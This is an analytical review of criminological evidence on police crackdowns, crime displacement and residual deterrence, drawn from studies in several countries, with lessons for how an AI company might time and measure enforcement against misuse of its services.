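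Researchers who have only one city to study, with no separate towns to compare, can use distance to look for spillovers. An experiment in Bogotá assigned 1,919 street segments to receive more policing, more city services, both or neither, and its analysis allowed for spillovers within 250 metres. Carvalho and Guerra studied surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, which police had not assigned at random. They divided the city into 2,562 cells, weighted each roadblock's influence on other cells by distance, and added time lags to look for later effects. Their estimates depend on the roadblocks' timing being unrelated to recent crime. They consider this plausible because the police were targeting traffic offences and wanted to be unpredictable.

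### False readings and how to spot them

**More searching finds more offences.** Recorded drug crime in Camden's target area rose by 81 percent during the operation, against about 8 percent in the rest of the city. Ratcliffe and Breen attribute this largely to police looking harder, since drug offences generally enter the records only when an officer finds them. One sign of this effect is a rise in the offences enforcers detect without a similar rise in those victims report. Mazeika (2014), in *General and Specific Displacement Effects of Police Crackdowns*, therefore used citizens' calls to measure robbery in Washington, D.C., although visible police may encourage people to report more. An AI company can reduce the problem by running one unchanged classifier at one threshold on a random sample of traffic from every period. If it moves reviewers from fraud to election content, it should expect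 recorded fraud to fall simply because fewer people are looking for it.

**Activity moves beyond the catchment.** Most policing studies look only a block or two away. Warning signs include activity rising in the control when the window opens, or known offenders turning up somewhere new. Cahill measured two rings around each housing site, one covering the first 1,000 feet and the other the next 1,000. Mazeika tracked later arrests anywhere in the city for 475 people with robbery records, about half linked to targeted hot spots and half to control ones. This method doesn't require guessing where offenders will go, but it misses anyone who avoids arrest or leaves the city.

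**A spillover can be too small to detect.** Weisburd and Green illustrate this with a trial of extra patrols at crime hot spots in Minneapolis. At one hot spot, a significant change amounted to 49 calls to the police, while the surrounding two blocks had 1,116 calls in a year. Even if all 49 calls had moved into those blocks, random variation between two years would be about as large, and a standard significance test would detect the shift less than one time in five. A wide confidence interval indicates this problem, but an analyst who reports only "no significant displacement" hides it. Before the window opens, the planner should calculate the smallest spillover the data could reveal. If that is larger than the expected gain, the study can't rule out complete displacement. Pooling several windows or catchments helps, but adding a larger area with little displaced activity makes detection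 harder.

Suppose a service averages 100 misuse reports a week and the company cracks down whenever the count reaches 130. Much of that excess is chance, so the next week's count will probably be lower whatever the company does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a Minneapolis trial of hot spots chosen because they were unusually busy, 13 of the 55 assigned extra patrols had a significant fall in crime calls, but so did seven with normal patrols. A fall that begins before the crackdown, or that also followed earlier peaks when nobody intervened, is a sign of regression to the mean. Setting crackdown dates by the calendar avoids much of this problem. If the company has to respond to spikes, it can randomise which ones it responds to, as Santos (2020) did with short flare-ups of burglary and theft from vehicles. Police responded to 114 flare-ups and gave no special response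 to 103, so both groups had the same tendency to subside on their own.

**Offenders act before an announced start.** In the closure example, misuse rose to 340 in the two weeks before the window. An analyst who used those weeks as the baseline would report a fall of 240, when the net reduction was 140, because the early misuse would raise the baseline and not be counted as displacement. Analysts can detect early misuse as an increase between the announcement and the start that the control doesn't share. The baseline should therefore end before the announcement, or before the first leak if the news gets out. If some users instead stop early because they think the crackdown has already begun, a baseline that includes those weeks will be too low and the crackdown will look less effective than it was.

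### What an AI company can and cannot see

An AI company's logs can record requests, refusals, filter alarms and bans, with the time and account for each. Most police forces have worse data, because the company's logs can include failed attempts. But if the company removes a feature's button from its app, it can no longer record people trying to use the feature. If it keeps the button and shows a notice when people click it, it can count those attempts. The company also needs to keep enough data for a baseline, which it can't do if it deletes its logs after a month and starts planning a week before the election.

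When an attempt stops, the logs can't show whether the user gave up, moved to another service or disguised the request well enough to pass the filter. They also don't show most of what happens to a scam message or fake image after it leaves the service. A company working only from its logs can therefore estimate how much misuse stopped and how much came early or late, but not v, the share that changed venue.

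Outside data can fill part of this gap, though each source has a weakness.

| Outside data | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic and app downloads | A move to rival services as the window opens | Includes honest users who lost a feature |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Interest in tools without a provider watching | One download can serve for months |
| Reports to banks, schools and victim hotlines | Harm, whichever tool the offender used | Often late, and victims rarely know the tool |
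| Posts in forums where offenders trade advice | Where persistent users are going | Covers a small and talkative group |
| Misuse counts from rival companies | Attempts on their services | Companies define and detect misuse differently |

These sources are most useful together. If downloads of a rival image app jump on the day of a closure but reports of fake images don't, most of the people who moved may have been honest users. If both rise in the country with the closure and neither rises in the control country, displacement is the more likely explanation. The company has to agree on definitions and arrange access to the hotline and rival data before the window opens, or it will have no earlier counts to compare with the later ones.

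## What police crackdowns show about waiting and moving

Criminologists have studied displacement in place far more often than displacement in time, mainly because studying displacement in time requires someone to keep counting crimes after the officers have left. The work of the few researchers who did this matters most to a planner whose measures will end on a known date.

### After the officers leave

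In 1990 Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns on offences such as drug dealing, prostitution and drink-driving. Fifteen showed initial deterrence. In most of the longer crackdowns the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while police were still adding officers or penalties. Five studies with data from after the crackdown showed residual deterrence, meaning the effect continued after the crackdown ended. In two of them, this residual effect lasted longer than the crackdown had.

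Sherman therefore proposed short crackdowns that rotate among targets. In the hypothetical town with 100 bag thefts a week, four weeks of doubled patrols prevented 115 thefts while they ran, 75 of them in the first two weeks. Two weeks in each of two similar towns would prevent 150 with the same number of patrols, and any residual deterrence would prevent more without extra patrols.

Case studies are weak evidence of residual deterrence because police tend to crack down when crime is unusually high, and regression to the mean can then look like a lasting effect.

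Philadelphia provided a better test. In 2009 its police sent 240 new officers to patrol on foot in 60 violent hot spots, which are small areas with a lot of crime. Researchers chose the 60 at random from a list of 120. Pairs of officers patrolled each beat 16 hours a day, five days a week, for either 12 or 22 weeks, depending on when the officers graduated from the police academy. Sorg and colleagues later used the records to study how the effect changed over time and what happened in the three months after the patrols ended.

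Violent crime in the 22-week beats was an estimated 22 percent lower than in the control beats during the first fortnight, but only 2 percent lower during the last. The researchers found no significant decay of the effect in the 12-week beats, and they take this contrast as some support for short crackdowns.

The contrast between the 12-week and 22-week beats is weaker than it sounds. The estimated fade was steeper in the 12-week beats, at about 4.5 percentage points a fortnight against 2 in the 22-week beats, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The 22-week beats were also more violent to begin with, and their patrols started in March instead of July. The model tests for decay by replacing a simple marker for "patrols present" with a countdown from 11 in the first fortnight to 1 in the last. A steady effect would also correlate with that countdown, so a significant result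 is compatible with decay but doesn't establish it.

After the patrols officially ended, neither group of beats differed significantly from the controls. Some commanders had kept officers on foot anyway, which if anything should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

A rough check of the counts complicates this. In the three months before the patrols, the target beats had about 359 violent crimes and the controls about 296. If that gap had persisted, the targets would have had about 393 during three months of patrols, but they had 306. That difference is roughly the source of the original evaluation's figure of 90 prevented crimes. The same calculation gives 67 fewer crimes than expected in the three months afterwards, which would be a large residual effect. More likely, violent crime in the target beats was unusually high that spring, since it had been nearly level with the controls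 over the year before. In that case, both 90 and 67 are too high. Sorg and colleagues' models are safer on this point because they use the longer baseline.

The original evaluation also found 37 additional crimes in the streets around the target beats. When the patrols ended, crime in those streets fell from 371 to 316, about 37 fewer than the 353 expected from the trend in the control areas. The target beats had about 16 more crimes than expected. Sorg and colleagues suggest that some offenders who had moved a few blocks away came back, which they call inverse displacement. They describe this as "only speculative", because residents may have spent more time outdoors when the streets felt safer, making them easier victims. Both changes are also small enough to be due to chance. Even if offenders did come back, they had postponed crimes only if they then committed more than usual.

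Carvalho and Guerra used the surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, to check whether offenders waited out the police over hours instead of months. They matched 3,423 roadblocks to the robberies and murders recorded in each six-hour period of 2012 and 2013. A typical roadblock lasted five and a half hours, and its six or so officers stopped 96 vehicles. From a fitted curve, they estimate that about three hours of policing within a six-hour period reduced violent crime in the surrounding cell, about an eighth of a square kilometre, by 35 percent. The estimated effect is close to zero at six hours, perhaps because drivers have warned one another by then, but this estimate is not very reliable because it comes from the far end of a simple quadratic curve.

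Carvalho and Guerra conclude that police roadblocks caused neither residual deterrence nor temporal displacement of violent crime, although they refer to "lasting deterrent effects" in their abstract. They tested 16 periods after each roadblock, and the effects taken together were indistinguishable from zero. Violent crime was about 6 percent higher than usual in the first six hours, about 6 percent lower at 42 hours and 4.5 percent lower at 72. But a few of 16 results can easily look significant by chance, so these differences don't establish that offenders wait for the police to leave, know they won't return the same day, and grow nervous again by the third day.

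Other research supports the same conclusion, with one exception. Police raids on crack houses reduced calls for help, according to Sorg and colleagues, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. In Dallas, a study of patrol cars called away from their beats found that a 10 percent drop in police presence raised crime by 7 percent, so offenders seem to notice an absence quickly. The exception is a trial in Jersey City, New Jersey, where drug markets had fewer calls about disorder than control markets for seven months after a series of crackdowns. But police there had also worked with local businesses and kept up maintenance patrols, so their efforts did not simply stop when the crackdowns ended.

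A planner should probably not count on any residual deterrence. The police studies are less useful for estimating t, the share of prevented acts that move in time. The weather study suggested a fifth to a quarter. A fifth of Philadelphia's 90 prevented crimes is 18, and a count of about 300 varies by that much between periods by chance. Failing to find postponed crime in Philadelphia therefore doesn't justify setting t at zero.

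### Around the corner

Most evaluations of policing treat displacement as a side issue. Sorg and colleagues knew of only one hot spots study designed specifically to measure it, which David Weisburd and colleagues ran in Jersey City and published in 2006. The researchers picked one area known for street drug dealing and another known for prostitution. Police concentrated their efforts there, and the researchers sent observers to watch the surrounding blocks. Crime fell in those blocks too, rather than moving into them.

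The researchers also interviewed offenders, which few studies of this kind do. Dealers explained that they could not simply set up on somebody else's territory. Women selling sex knew the people and the risks on their own streets and disliked working on unfamiliar ones. Some offenders instead changed how they worked, for example by arranging meetings in advance, which a count of street activity in the next block would miss. The study is therefore good evidence that offending did not move to nearby streets, but weaker evidence against displacement in general.

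Larger reviews mostly agree with it. In Bowers and colleagues' 2011 review, the average change in catchment areas was not significant, but it leaned towards diffusion of benefits. A 2014 review by Cody Telep and colleagues looked at larger areas, where displaced crime has more room to appear, and again found diffusion at least as common as displacement. The largest review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised trials. Where researchers measured nearby effects, they found diffusion on average.

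These reviews are mainly about lasting patrols. Braga and colleagues included a crackdown only if the police gave the place some continuing attention, through further crackdowns or follow-up patrols, so a two-week operation that then stopped would not have qualified. Their search ended in February 2017. Among newer work, Carvalho and Guerra describe an evaluation in Dallas where violent crime fell by 11 percent at targeted hot spots in the first year, with no sign of displacement. The Dallas programme is meant to run for three to five years.

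Offenders can't wait out permanent patrols, so they have more reason to move than offenders who face a two-week operation. If few of them move, a short crackdown in the same kind of place shouldn't push many offenders into nearby areas either. But permanent patrols, like the helmet laws, can't show how many offenders would have waited out a temporary measure. The Philadelphia trial, which was temporary and randomised, found more displacement than the averages suggest, with 37 displaced crimes offsetting two-fifths of the gain.

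### Bogotá and Mexico

The Bogotá experiment with 1,919 street segments is the most serious challenge to the optimistic reviews. Police spent 84 percent more time on the chosen streets over eight months. According to Carvalho and Guerra, the extra patrols had a negligible direct effect on crime, while an estimated 872 crimes moved to streets within 250 metres.

Those two results are hard to reconcile, because crime can't have moved away from the patrolled streets unless it fell there. Perhaps it did fall modestly, and the experiment measured the change imprecisely. The estimate of 872 is also less certain than it looks, because it adds up tiny average increases over a great many streets, so a small error in the average becomes a large error in the total. Christopher Blattman and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that mainly property crime was displaced. Homicides and rapes may have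 fallen across the city, but the evidence was only suggestive. For property crime, at least, a planner in Bogotá who counted only the patrolled streets would have overstated the benefit.

The economist Melissa Dell found clearer displacement in Mexico. From 2006, Felipe Calderón's government fought the drug trade with police and soldiers, and mayors from his party tended to cooperate with the government. Dell compared towns where the party's candidate for mayor had narrowly won with towns where the candidate had narrowly lost. The outcome of a very close election is nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

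Drug-related violence rose sharply in the towns where the party won. Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the local traffickers and that rivals then fought to take over. To see where the drugs went, she built a model of the road network in which traffickers take the cheapest route to the US border and a hostile mayor makes a town more expensive to cross. The model predicted which other towns the traffic would pass through, and violence rose along those routes.

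Dell had therefore named the places where displacement should appear before checking whether it did. This is a stricter test than checking the area around the target, and Cornish and Clarke's theory can make predictions only if those places are named in advance. However, these crackdowns lasted for much of a mayor's term, and traffickers would be unlikely to set up a new route to avoid a two-week crackdown.

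### Why the studies disagree

| Place | Extra enforcement | Area watched | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Temporary: 12 or 22 weeks | About two blocks | Violent crime, two-fifths of the gain |
| Fortaleza | Temporary: a few hours at a time | Up to 1.5 km | Nothing detectable |
| Jersey City | Sustained for the study | One or two blocks | Nothing, and nearby blocks improved |
| Bogotá | Eight months | 250 metres | Mainly property crime |
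| Mexico | Lasting: a mayor's term | National road network | Drug traffic and violence |

Researchers who find no displacement are often said to have looked too close to the target. That explanation fits Mexico, where drugs could reappear several towns away, but not Bogotá, where the distance was 250 metres, not much more than the two blocks researchers usually watch. It also doesn't explain why Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement at 1.5 kilometres.

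Low statistical power explains more. If all the violent crime that a Fortaleza roadblock prevented had moved evenly into the roughly 17 cells within a kilometre, violent crime in each would have risen by about 2 percent. The margin of error around Carvalho and Guerra's estimate includes a rise of nearly 3 percent, so their data are compatible with both no displacement and complete displacement.

Profit must matter to some extent. The displacement that Sherman's review found came from four studies of drug crackdowns, and Mexico's traffickers would have lost a fortune by stopping. But Jersey City's street dealers also worked for profit, and they didn't move. They differed from the traffickers in depending more on one place. A dealer who moves to the next block loses his regular customers and the tolerance of other dealers, while a smuggler can use another road. Payment fraud and mass-produced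 propaganda seem more like smuggling, because a scam message works equally well whichever chatbot wrote it.

The type of offence follows roughly the same pattern. In Newark, New Jersey, a foot patrol operation reduced shootings and serious assaults, but robbery shifted to other times and places, according to the summary by Carvalho and Guerra. Bogotá showed a similar split between property crime and the most violent crimes. Someone who wants money can steal it on another street tomorrow, while a fight outside a bar mostly depends on those two people being there that evening. Philadelphia's figures don't help here because they combine robbery with assault and murder.

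Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the amount of enforcement rather than in how offenders respond. In Essex, England, police gave a changing set of small areas ten extra minutes of patrol a day and saw no fall in crime. With so little enforcement, there was probably nothing to displace. A finding of "no displacement" is informative only if the crackdown prevented something, so it makes sense to look at B, the number of acts stopped, before v.

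### The 2025 surge in Washington

In August 2025 the US president declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, and sent in about 2,000 National Guard soldiers and federal agents besides. The city's police had roughly 1,200 officers available for patrol. Few crackdowns have been this large or sudden, and since nobody expected it, offenders had no chance to act before it began.

Gonzalez (2026), in *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, compared 25 police areas that had troops with 274 areas outside the city, in Baltimore, Alexandria and two Maryland counties. He also subtracted the changes around the same date in earlier years to remove seasonal patterns. He estimates that each week the areas with troops had 44 fewer thefts, 20 fewer vehicle thefts and 5 fewer robberies, but 3 more assaults with a dangerous weapon. Homicide and burglary did not detectably change.

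In a second evaluation, *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing*, Battistin, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compare crime on each block with that block's usual level for the same week of the year. They estimate that crime fell by about 24 percent, with nearly all of the drop in opportunistic property crime, and find no measurable effect on violence. The city's police had not changed where they patrolled when the soldiers arrived, which rules out a shift in police patrols as the explanation.

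The two evaluations agree on theft but disagree on robbery. Battistin and colleagues see a decline in robbery that began before August and continued. Gonzalez's week-by-week estimates also show robbery falling before the troops arrived, although a method that matches the earlier trend more closely does show a drop afterwards. Robbery soared in Washington in 2023 but not in the neighbouring areas, so Gonzalez left that year out, while Battistin and colleagues kept it in their baseline. The theft result looks reasonably safe, but Gonzalez's estimates for theft and vehicle theft lose their statistical significance when he uses crimes per resident instead of counts. His robbery estimate remains significant under that check, so neither study settles the matter.

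Both studies used the city's acoustic sensors, but Gonzalez reports a rise in gunshots after the deployment, and Battistin and colleagues report a fall of about 45 percent. Both could be right. The sensor data cover only Washington, so Gonzalez was presumably comparing areas with troops to areas without them. If weekly gunshots fell from 2 to 1 in a tourist district with soldiers and from 10 to 6 in a neighbourhood without any, that comparison would show a relative rise of 3 shots in the tourist district, even though gunfire fell in both places. Something like this is plausible because the troops went mainly to places near monuments and the White House, not to the most violent neighbourhoods.

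Gonzalez found no sign that crime moved into the parts of Washington without troops. Vehicle theft fell there by about as much as where the soldiers were, and theft may have fallen a little too. He suggests that checkpoints and number-plate checks worried car thieves well beyond the patrolled streets, whereas robbers need to worry only about who is nearby. This result does not fit the expectation that profitable, mobile offences will be the first to move. It also shows why the choice of control matters so much. When Gonzalez compared areas with and without troops inside the city, the effect on vehicle theft vanished because it had fallen in both.

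Offenders who left the city are harder to trace. Some of the control areas lie just across the boundary, and a thief who crossed it would raise crime there and make the deployment look more effective than it was. Such movement probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because 193 of the 274 control areas are in Baltimore, too far away for most displaced street crime. The results for theft, vehicle theft and robbery remained significant without Baltimore, but displacement could distort that test the most because nearby areas make up a larger share of its controls.

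The soldiers may also have reduced crime by keeping ordinary people at home. Restaurant bookings fell by about 17 percentage points relative to the rest of the country, though they recovered within a week, just as a citywide restaurant promotion began. Rail and bus journeys were about 15 to 17 percent below the usual seasonal pattern. A pickpocket who steals less because fewer people are out hasn't been deterred, and he will steal more when the crowds return. Gonzalez can't separate the effect of smaller crowds from deterrence. An AI company that closes a popular feature has the same difficulty, since misuse will fall partly because everybody's use has fallen.

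PBS's *The effectiveness and cost of the National Guard deployment in D.C* reports that the White House points to the federal officers and the wider programme as well as the soldiers. Neither evaluation can separate their effects, because they arrived together. Gonzalez values the crimes prevented in 30 days at $6.45 million and puts the cost of the Guard alone at about $90 million.

Neither study can show whether the thefts were prevented or postponed. Gonzalez followed crime only until 30 November 2025, and says that studying only the deployment period limits what he can learn about offenders who wait. Over those 16 weeks theft and vehicle theft declined gradually, with no sign of the decay that Sorg and colleagues reported from Philadelphia, but the soldiers were still there. The following summer, Michigan Public's *National Guard has done little to reduce violent crime in D.C* (2026)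 reported that their number was about to double to 5,000 for the country's 250th birthday. Researchers can't count any thefts that return after the deployment until the soldiers leave.

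## Choosing when to enforce: announced or random, short or long

Most planners have a fixed number of officers, reviewers or checks, and must decide whether to spread them evenly or concentrate them on a few days or in a few places.

### Why concentration can work

Suppose an offence is worth 10 to each offender, the penalty is 100, and the budget buys an average detection chance of 6 percent. If the police check at that rate every day, the expected penalty is 6 and everybody offends. If they instead check at 12 percent on half the days and not at all on the rest, the expected penalty on checking days rises to 12, so nobody offends on those days and the same budget stops half of all offences.

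This works only if offenders know which days carry the risk. Someone who knows that the police are out on half the days, but not which ones, still faces a 6 percent risk each day and offends every day.

Concentrating enforcement helps when the budget is too small to deter people every day. Any chance above 10 percent is enough to deter, so the police could cover almost 60 percent of the days instead of half. If the budget bought an average chance of 11 percent, spreading it evenly would deter everybody, and concentrating it would only leave some days without enforcement.

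Checks prevent fewer offences if some offenders wait for a day without them. If 100 people would each offend once a day for ten days, checks on five of the days stop 500 of the 1,000 offences. If offenders postpone 40 percent of those 500 to days without checks, the net reduction is 300 offences. At 80 percent it is 100, and at 100 percent it is zero.

Checking on consecutive days can prevent more offences than checking on alternating days, because offenders have to wait longer. Suppose an offence is worth 10 to the offender and loses 3 for each day of delay. If checks happen every other day, everyone who is blocked waits one day and still gains 7, so all 500 offences happen a day later. If checks run for five days in a row, offenders blocked on the first two days give up, because they would have to wait five and four days respectively and the offence would by then be worth less than nothing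 to them. Those blocked on the last three days still wait and offend. The five-day block therefore prevents 200 offences, provided nobody who has heard the dates acts early.

### Two formal treatments

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to speed enforcement. Telling pupils which topics will come up is like telling drivers which roads the police will watch, since pupils study those topics and neglect the others. Lazear concludes that exact announcements suit pupils who find learning difficult, because a small chance that any given topic will appear would not get them to study at all. Pupils who learn easily might study the whole syllabus on that small chance, and an announcement would give them a reason to skip the untested topics. The equivalent advice for enforcement is to announce crackdowns when offenders are hard to deter, and to keep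 them secret when a small risk of being caught in any given place is enough to deter offenders.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) starts with an imaginary population of 100, in which 50 people always obey the law and 50 break it unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders break the law. Now suppose half of each group has brown eyes and the other half blue. If the police check every brown-eyed person and no one else, only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders break the law.

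In the general model, people differ in how much they gain from an offence, and each offends if the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The police can't see anyone's gain, but they know how gains are distributed. The best way for them to enforce the law depends on how offending changes as the chance of detection rises, as two invented populations illustrate.

| Detection chance | Offenders, if people respond late | Offenders, if people respond early |
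|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 100 | 100 |
| 6 percent for everyone | 95 | 65 |
| 12 percent for everyone | 60 | 60 |
| 0 for half, 12 percent for half | 80 | 80 |

Police with a budget that averages 6 percent should concentrate it on the late responders, which leaves 80 offenders instead of 95. They should spread it evenly across the early responders, because concentrating it would raise the number of offenders from 65 to 80. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police essentially never need more than two levels of intensity. They also show that a force using two levels should spend any extra money on widening the crackdown rather than intensifying it.

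Critics of Lazear object that he assumes no enforcement outside the announced area. They argue that it is usually better to keep some there, and this matters in practice.

The model assumes that people know how intensely the police are watching them and can't easily switch groups, as when groups are defined by eye colour. Nobody in the model misjudges the risk, whereas Sherman's case for short, rotating crackdowns relies on offenders misjudging it.

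### Announced radar checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the model on highways in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced radar checks through newspapers, radio, the internet and local shops. An announcement named a stretch of road and a six-hour period but not the direction, the exact spot or the hours of operation. An announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing a working radar on the two main highways from about 1 or 2 percent to between 20 and 24 percent.

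After adjusting for traffic, visibility and the calendar, announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by an estimated 5 to 15.5 percent on one main highway and 8 to 10 percent on the other. On a third, shorter highway, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Even where speeding fell, roughly nine in ten speeders carried on, although the risk had risen more than tenfold. Many may not have heard the announcement. Whatever the reason, real drivers responded much less than the offenders in the 6 and 12 percent example.

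The police behaved much as the model predicts. When their annual limit on tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they announced checks five times as often but kept each check about as intense. But a force following a simple rota might have done the same without any theory. Eeckhout told the Barcelona School of Economics that the police didn't really know why announcing checks worked.

The assumption that people can't switch also fits speeding. Driving 20 km/h slower over a 40 km stretch adds about three minutes to a journey, so hardly anyone would delay it by three hours to avoid slowing down.

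### Germany's one-day speed checks

Since 2012, German states have run a larger version called the *Blitzmarathon*, or speed-trap marathon. The police announce the date a week or more in advance and publish most of the locations a few days before. An average county has about six temporary speed traps on an ordinary day and 24 on a marathon day.

Bauernschuster and Rekers (2022), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, studied seven of these enforcement days between 2012 and 2014. They used 1.5 million police accident reports to compare counties that took part with counties that did not, allowing for season, weekday, weather and school holidays. Accidents fell by 7.5 percent on the day and slight injuries by 8.5 percent. The estimates for serious injuries and deaths were also negative but not statistically significant.

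Accidents were back at their usual level in the three days after the police stopped enforcement, even though newspapers were still covering the campaign. They did not rise above that level, so drivers do not seem to have compensated by driving faster afterward.

Drivers didn't speed more beforehand either. In the three days before a marathon, there were 4.7 percent fewer accidents than usual, though this could be chance. Bauernschuster and Rekers suggest that some drivers had heard about the campaign but forgotten the exact date. If so, the announcement deterred some speeding shortly before the campaign began.

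The police also hoped to teach drivers about the dangers of speeding, but accidents did not fall on the many stretches of motorway without a speed limit, where drivers had heard the same warnings and had no fine to fear. Bavaria twice extended the extra checks by a week, and accidents stayed down by about as much as on the first day. The data are too sparse to show whether the effect was fading by the end of the week.

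Spiegel Online's *Blitzmarathons offenbar wirkungslos* (2020) reports partly contrary evidence from RWTH Aachen University, where researchers found that average speeds around Cologne were two to three km/h lower after a marathon. There may have been a local drop of about that size. But Bauernschuster and Rekers found that average speeds fell by only 1.7 km/h on marathon days, in the regions where they had data, so a lasting nationwide drop of two to three km/h should have been visible in the accident figures.

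A press release about the research, idw's *Speed-Trap Campaigns Slow Down Speeding Motorists Only Briefly* (2020), calls the campaigns "ultimately ineffective". That is fair if the aim was to change drivers' habits, but the campaigns did make the roads safer on the day. The remaining question is whether that benefit justified the cost. Bauernschuster and Rekers estimate that the seven marathons saved €9.5 million to €11 million and took police time worth €9.6 million to €19.2 million. The savings include their uncertain estimates for serious injuries and deaths.

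The German result is good evidence that an announced crackdown can reduce harm on a chosen date, but poor evidence about whether offenders will wait until it ends. A driver who slows down on Thursday has no more reason to speed on Friday, while a fraudster who holds back messages on Thursday can still send them later.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan could avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, run with the state's police, that covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Before the trial, each station's chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held evening checkpoints only on the top-ranked road, some rotated them at random among all three, and the control stations carried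 on as before. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week and the length of the campaign from one month to three.

The control stations did almost no checking. Observers visited them on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent over the campaign and the 90 days after it. (In the paper's abstract, these figures refer to rotating checkpoints alone, but in the main text they cover all the stations with checkpoints.) Nearly all of the reduction came from rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent, though the estimate for deaths is uncertain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

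Drivers seem to have learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The police caught fewer drunk drivers per night there the more often they checked, while the number held steady at rotating checkpoints. The traffic counts are consistent with this, and they fell by far more than drunk drivers alone could account for, so sober people were avoiding the police as well.

Daytime accidents rose in the areas with rotating enforcement, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that rotation may have led people to travel earlier in the day. The rise was not statistically significant, but an evaluation that counted only night-time accidents would have missed it.

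In the rotating areas, accidents fell almost as much in the three months after the checkpoints ended as during the campaign. This is some of the best evidence of residual deterrence from any crackdown, and it contrasts sharply with the German result. German drivers knew that the extra checks would last one day, whereas drivers in Rajasthan had no end date and, because the checkpoints moved around, could infer little from an evening without one.

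Banerjee and colleagues then built a model of how drivers learn, fitted it to the trial, and simulated the best way to use 20 checkpoints per station over 120 days.

| What drivers believe at the start | Best length | Share of checks on the main road | Simulated fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know a campaign has begun | 100 days | 40 percent | 67 percent |
| They know it has begun, but not how long or intense it is | 105 days | 40 percent | 72 percent |
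| They know the police's usual pattern | 20 days | 90 percent | 97 percent |

Early campaigns have to be long to change drivers' expectation that checks will last only a few days. Once drivers know that a campaign usually means three weeks of checks, including some on the other roads, a short campaign on the main road is enough to keep them at home. The first crackdown may therefore need to run longer than later ones. The 97 percent in the last row is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it comes from a simulation that assumes beliefs nobody in Rajasthan held.

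The Belgian and Indian studies seem to disagree about concentrating enforcement in one place, but drivers in Rajasthan could avoid it more easily. Those who met a fixed checkpoint could take a road where the police never appeared, while Belgian drivers had no good alternative to the highway. Both studies also support partial secrecy. The Belgian police announced the stretch of road and hid the radar, and in the Rajasthan simulation the police announced the campaign but kept the checkpoints unpredictable.

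### How long to stay

The best-known advice on duration comes from a 1995 study by the criminologist Christopher Koper, who used observers' records from the Minneapolis hot spots trial to see how long a street corner stayed quiet after a patrol left. Driving through achieved little, and a stop had to last about ten minutes to do noticeably better. Longer stops produced longer quiet periods up to about 15 minutes, after which extra time added less and less. Police trainers call this the Koper curve, and it is the usual argument for many short, unpredictable visits instead of one long one.

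The curve shows a correlation, since officers chose how long to stay and may have left sooner when they expected trouble elsewhere. It also describes one patrol at one street corner, so it doesn't show how many days a fraud filter should stay on. The general pattern may still carry over, in that a visit that is too short achieves almost nothing and a long one wastes time that could be spent elsewhere.

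A 2017 experiment by the economists Dai, Galeotti and Villeval compared schedules for ticket inspections more directly. Public transport passengers played a game in which they decided, over many rounds, whether to buy a ticket. Random inspections worked better than concentrated crackdowns. Long crackdowns reduced fare-dodging while they lasted, but it surged as soon as they ended. Announcing inspections led to more fare-dodging in the rounds without them.

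These results are the opposite of what the German police saw, and the risk of being caught outside the crackdown may explain part of the difference. Passengers who hear that inspectors are coming on Tuesday can infer that they won't be checked on Wednesday. In Germany, drivers still faced permanent cameras and the usual temporary speed traps on other days. This is why Eeckhout and colleagues' objection to leaving the remaining time unenforced matters in practice. The experiment was a game with small stakes, though, and players lost nothing by waiting until the next round to cheat, so it resembles online misuse more than speeding.

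Offenders may also stay away after a crackdown because they correctly judge that the risk is still high. Dilme and Garrett (2015) base their theory of residual deterrence on the cost of moving enforcement resources. If moving officers is expensive, a force that has just made a well-publicised arrest will probably stay a while, so a sensible offender will hold off. The same reasoning suggests less residual deterrence online, because a company can switch off a filter in seconds and offenders can infer little from past enforcement about whether it is still on.

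### Banning accounts in batches

Online enforcers who keep their timing secret often do so by delaying penalties. Game companies, including Valve and Blizzard, have held back bans on players they had already caught cheating, then banned a large group at once. They do this to hide how they detected the cheating.

If a company bans accounts within minutes of detecting a cheat, the person who sells the cheating software can create ten accounts, switch on a different feature in each, and see which ones survive. If the company issues the bans together three weeks later, the seller learns that it detected something, but not which feature, version or day was responsible. Fraudsters and spammers can test a platform's filters in the same way.

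Delaying bans lets known cheaters carry on in the meantime. Suppose a company takes 20 days to build a detector for a new cheat. If it bans immediately, the seller works out what was detected and fixes the cheat in 2 days, so players face cheating on 20 of every 22 days, or 91% of the time. If the company waits 30 days before banning, each round of cheating lasts 50 days. If the seller then needs 5 days for the fix, the proportion is the same, at 50 of every 55 days. If the seller needs 40 days, it falls to 50 of every 90 days, or 56%.

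In general, a delay reduces harm overall only if it lengthens the quiet period by a larger factor than the harmful one. Here the harmful period grows from 20 days to 50, so the quiet period must become more than two and a half times as long. This calculation assumes that every day of harm is equally bad and that banned cheaters stay away until the fix arrives. If they can open new accounts and use another seller's software the same evening, the delay helps very little.

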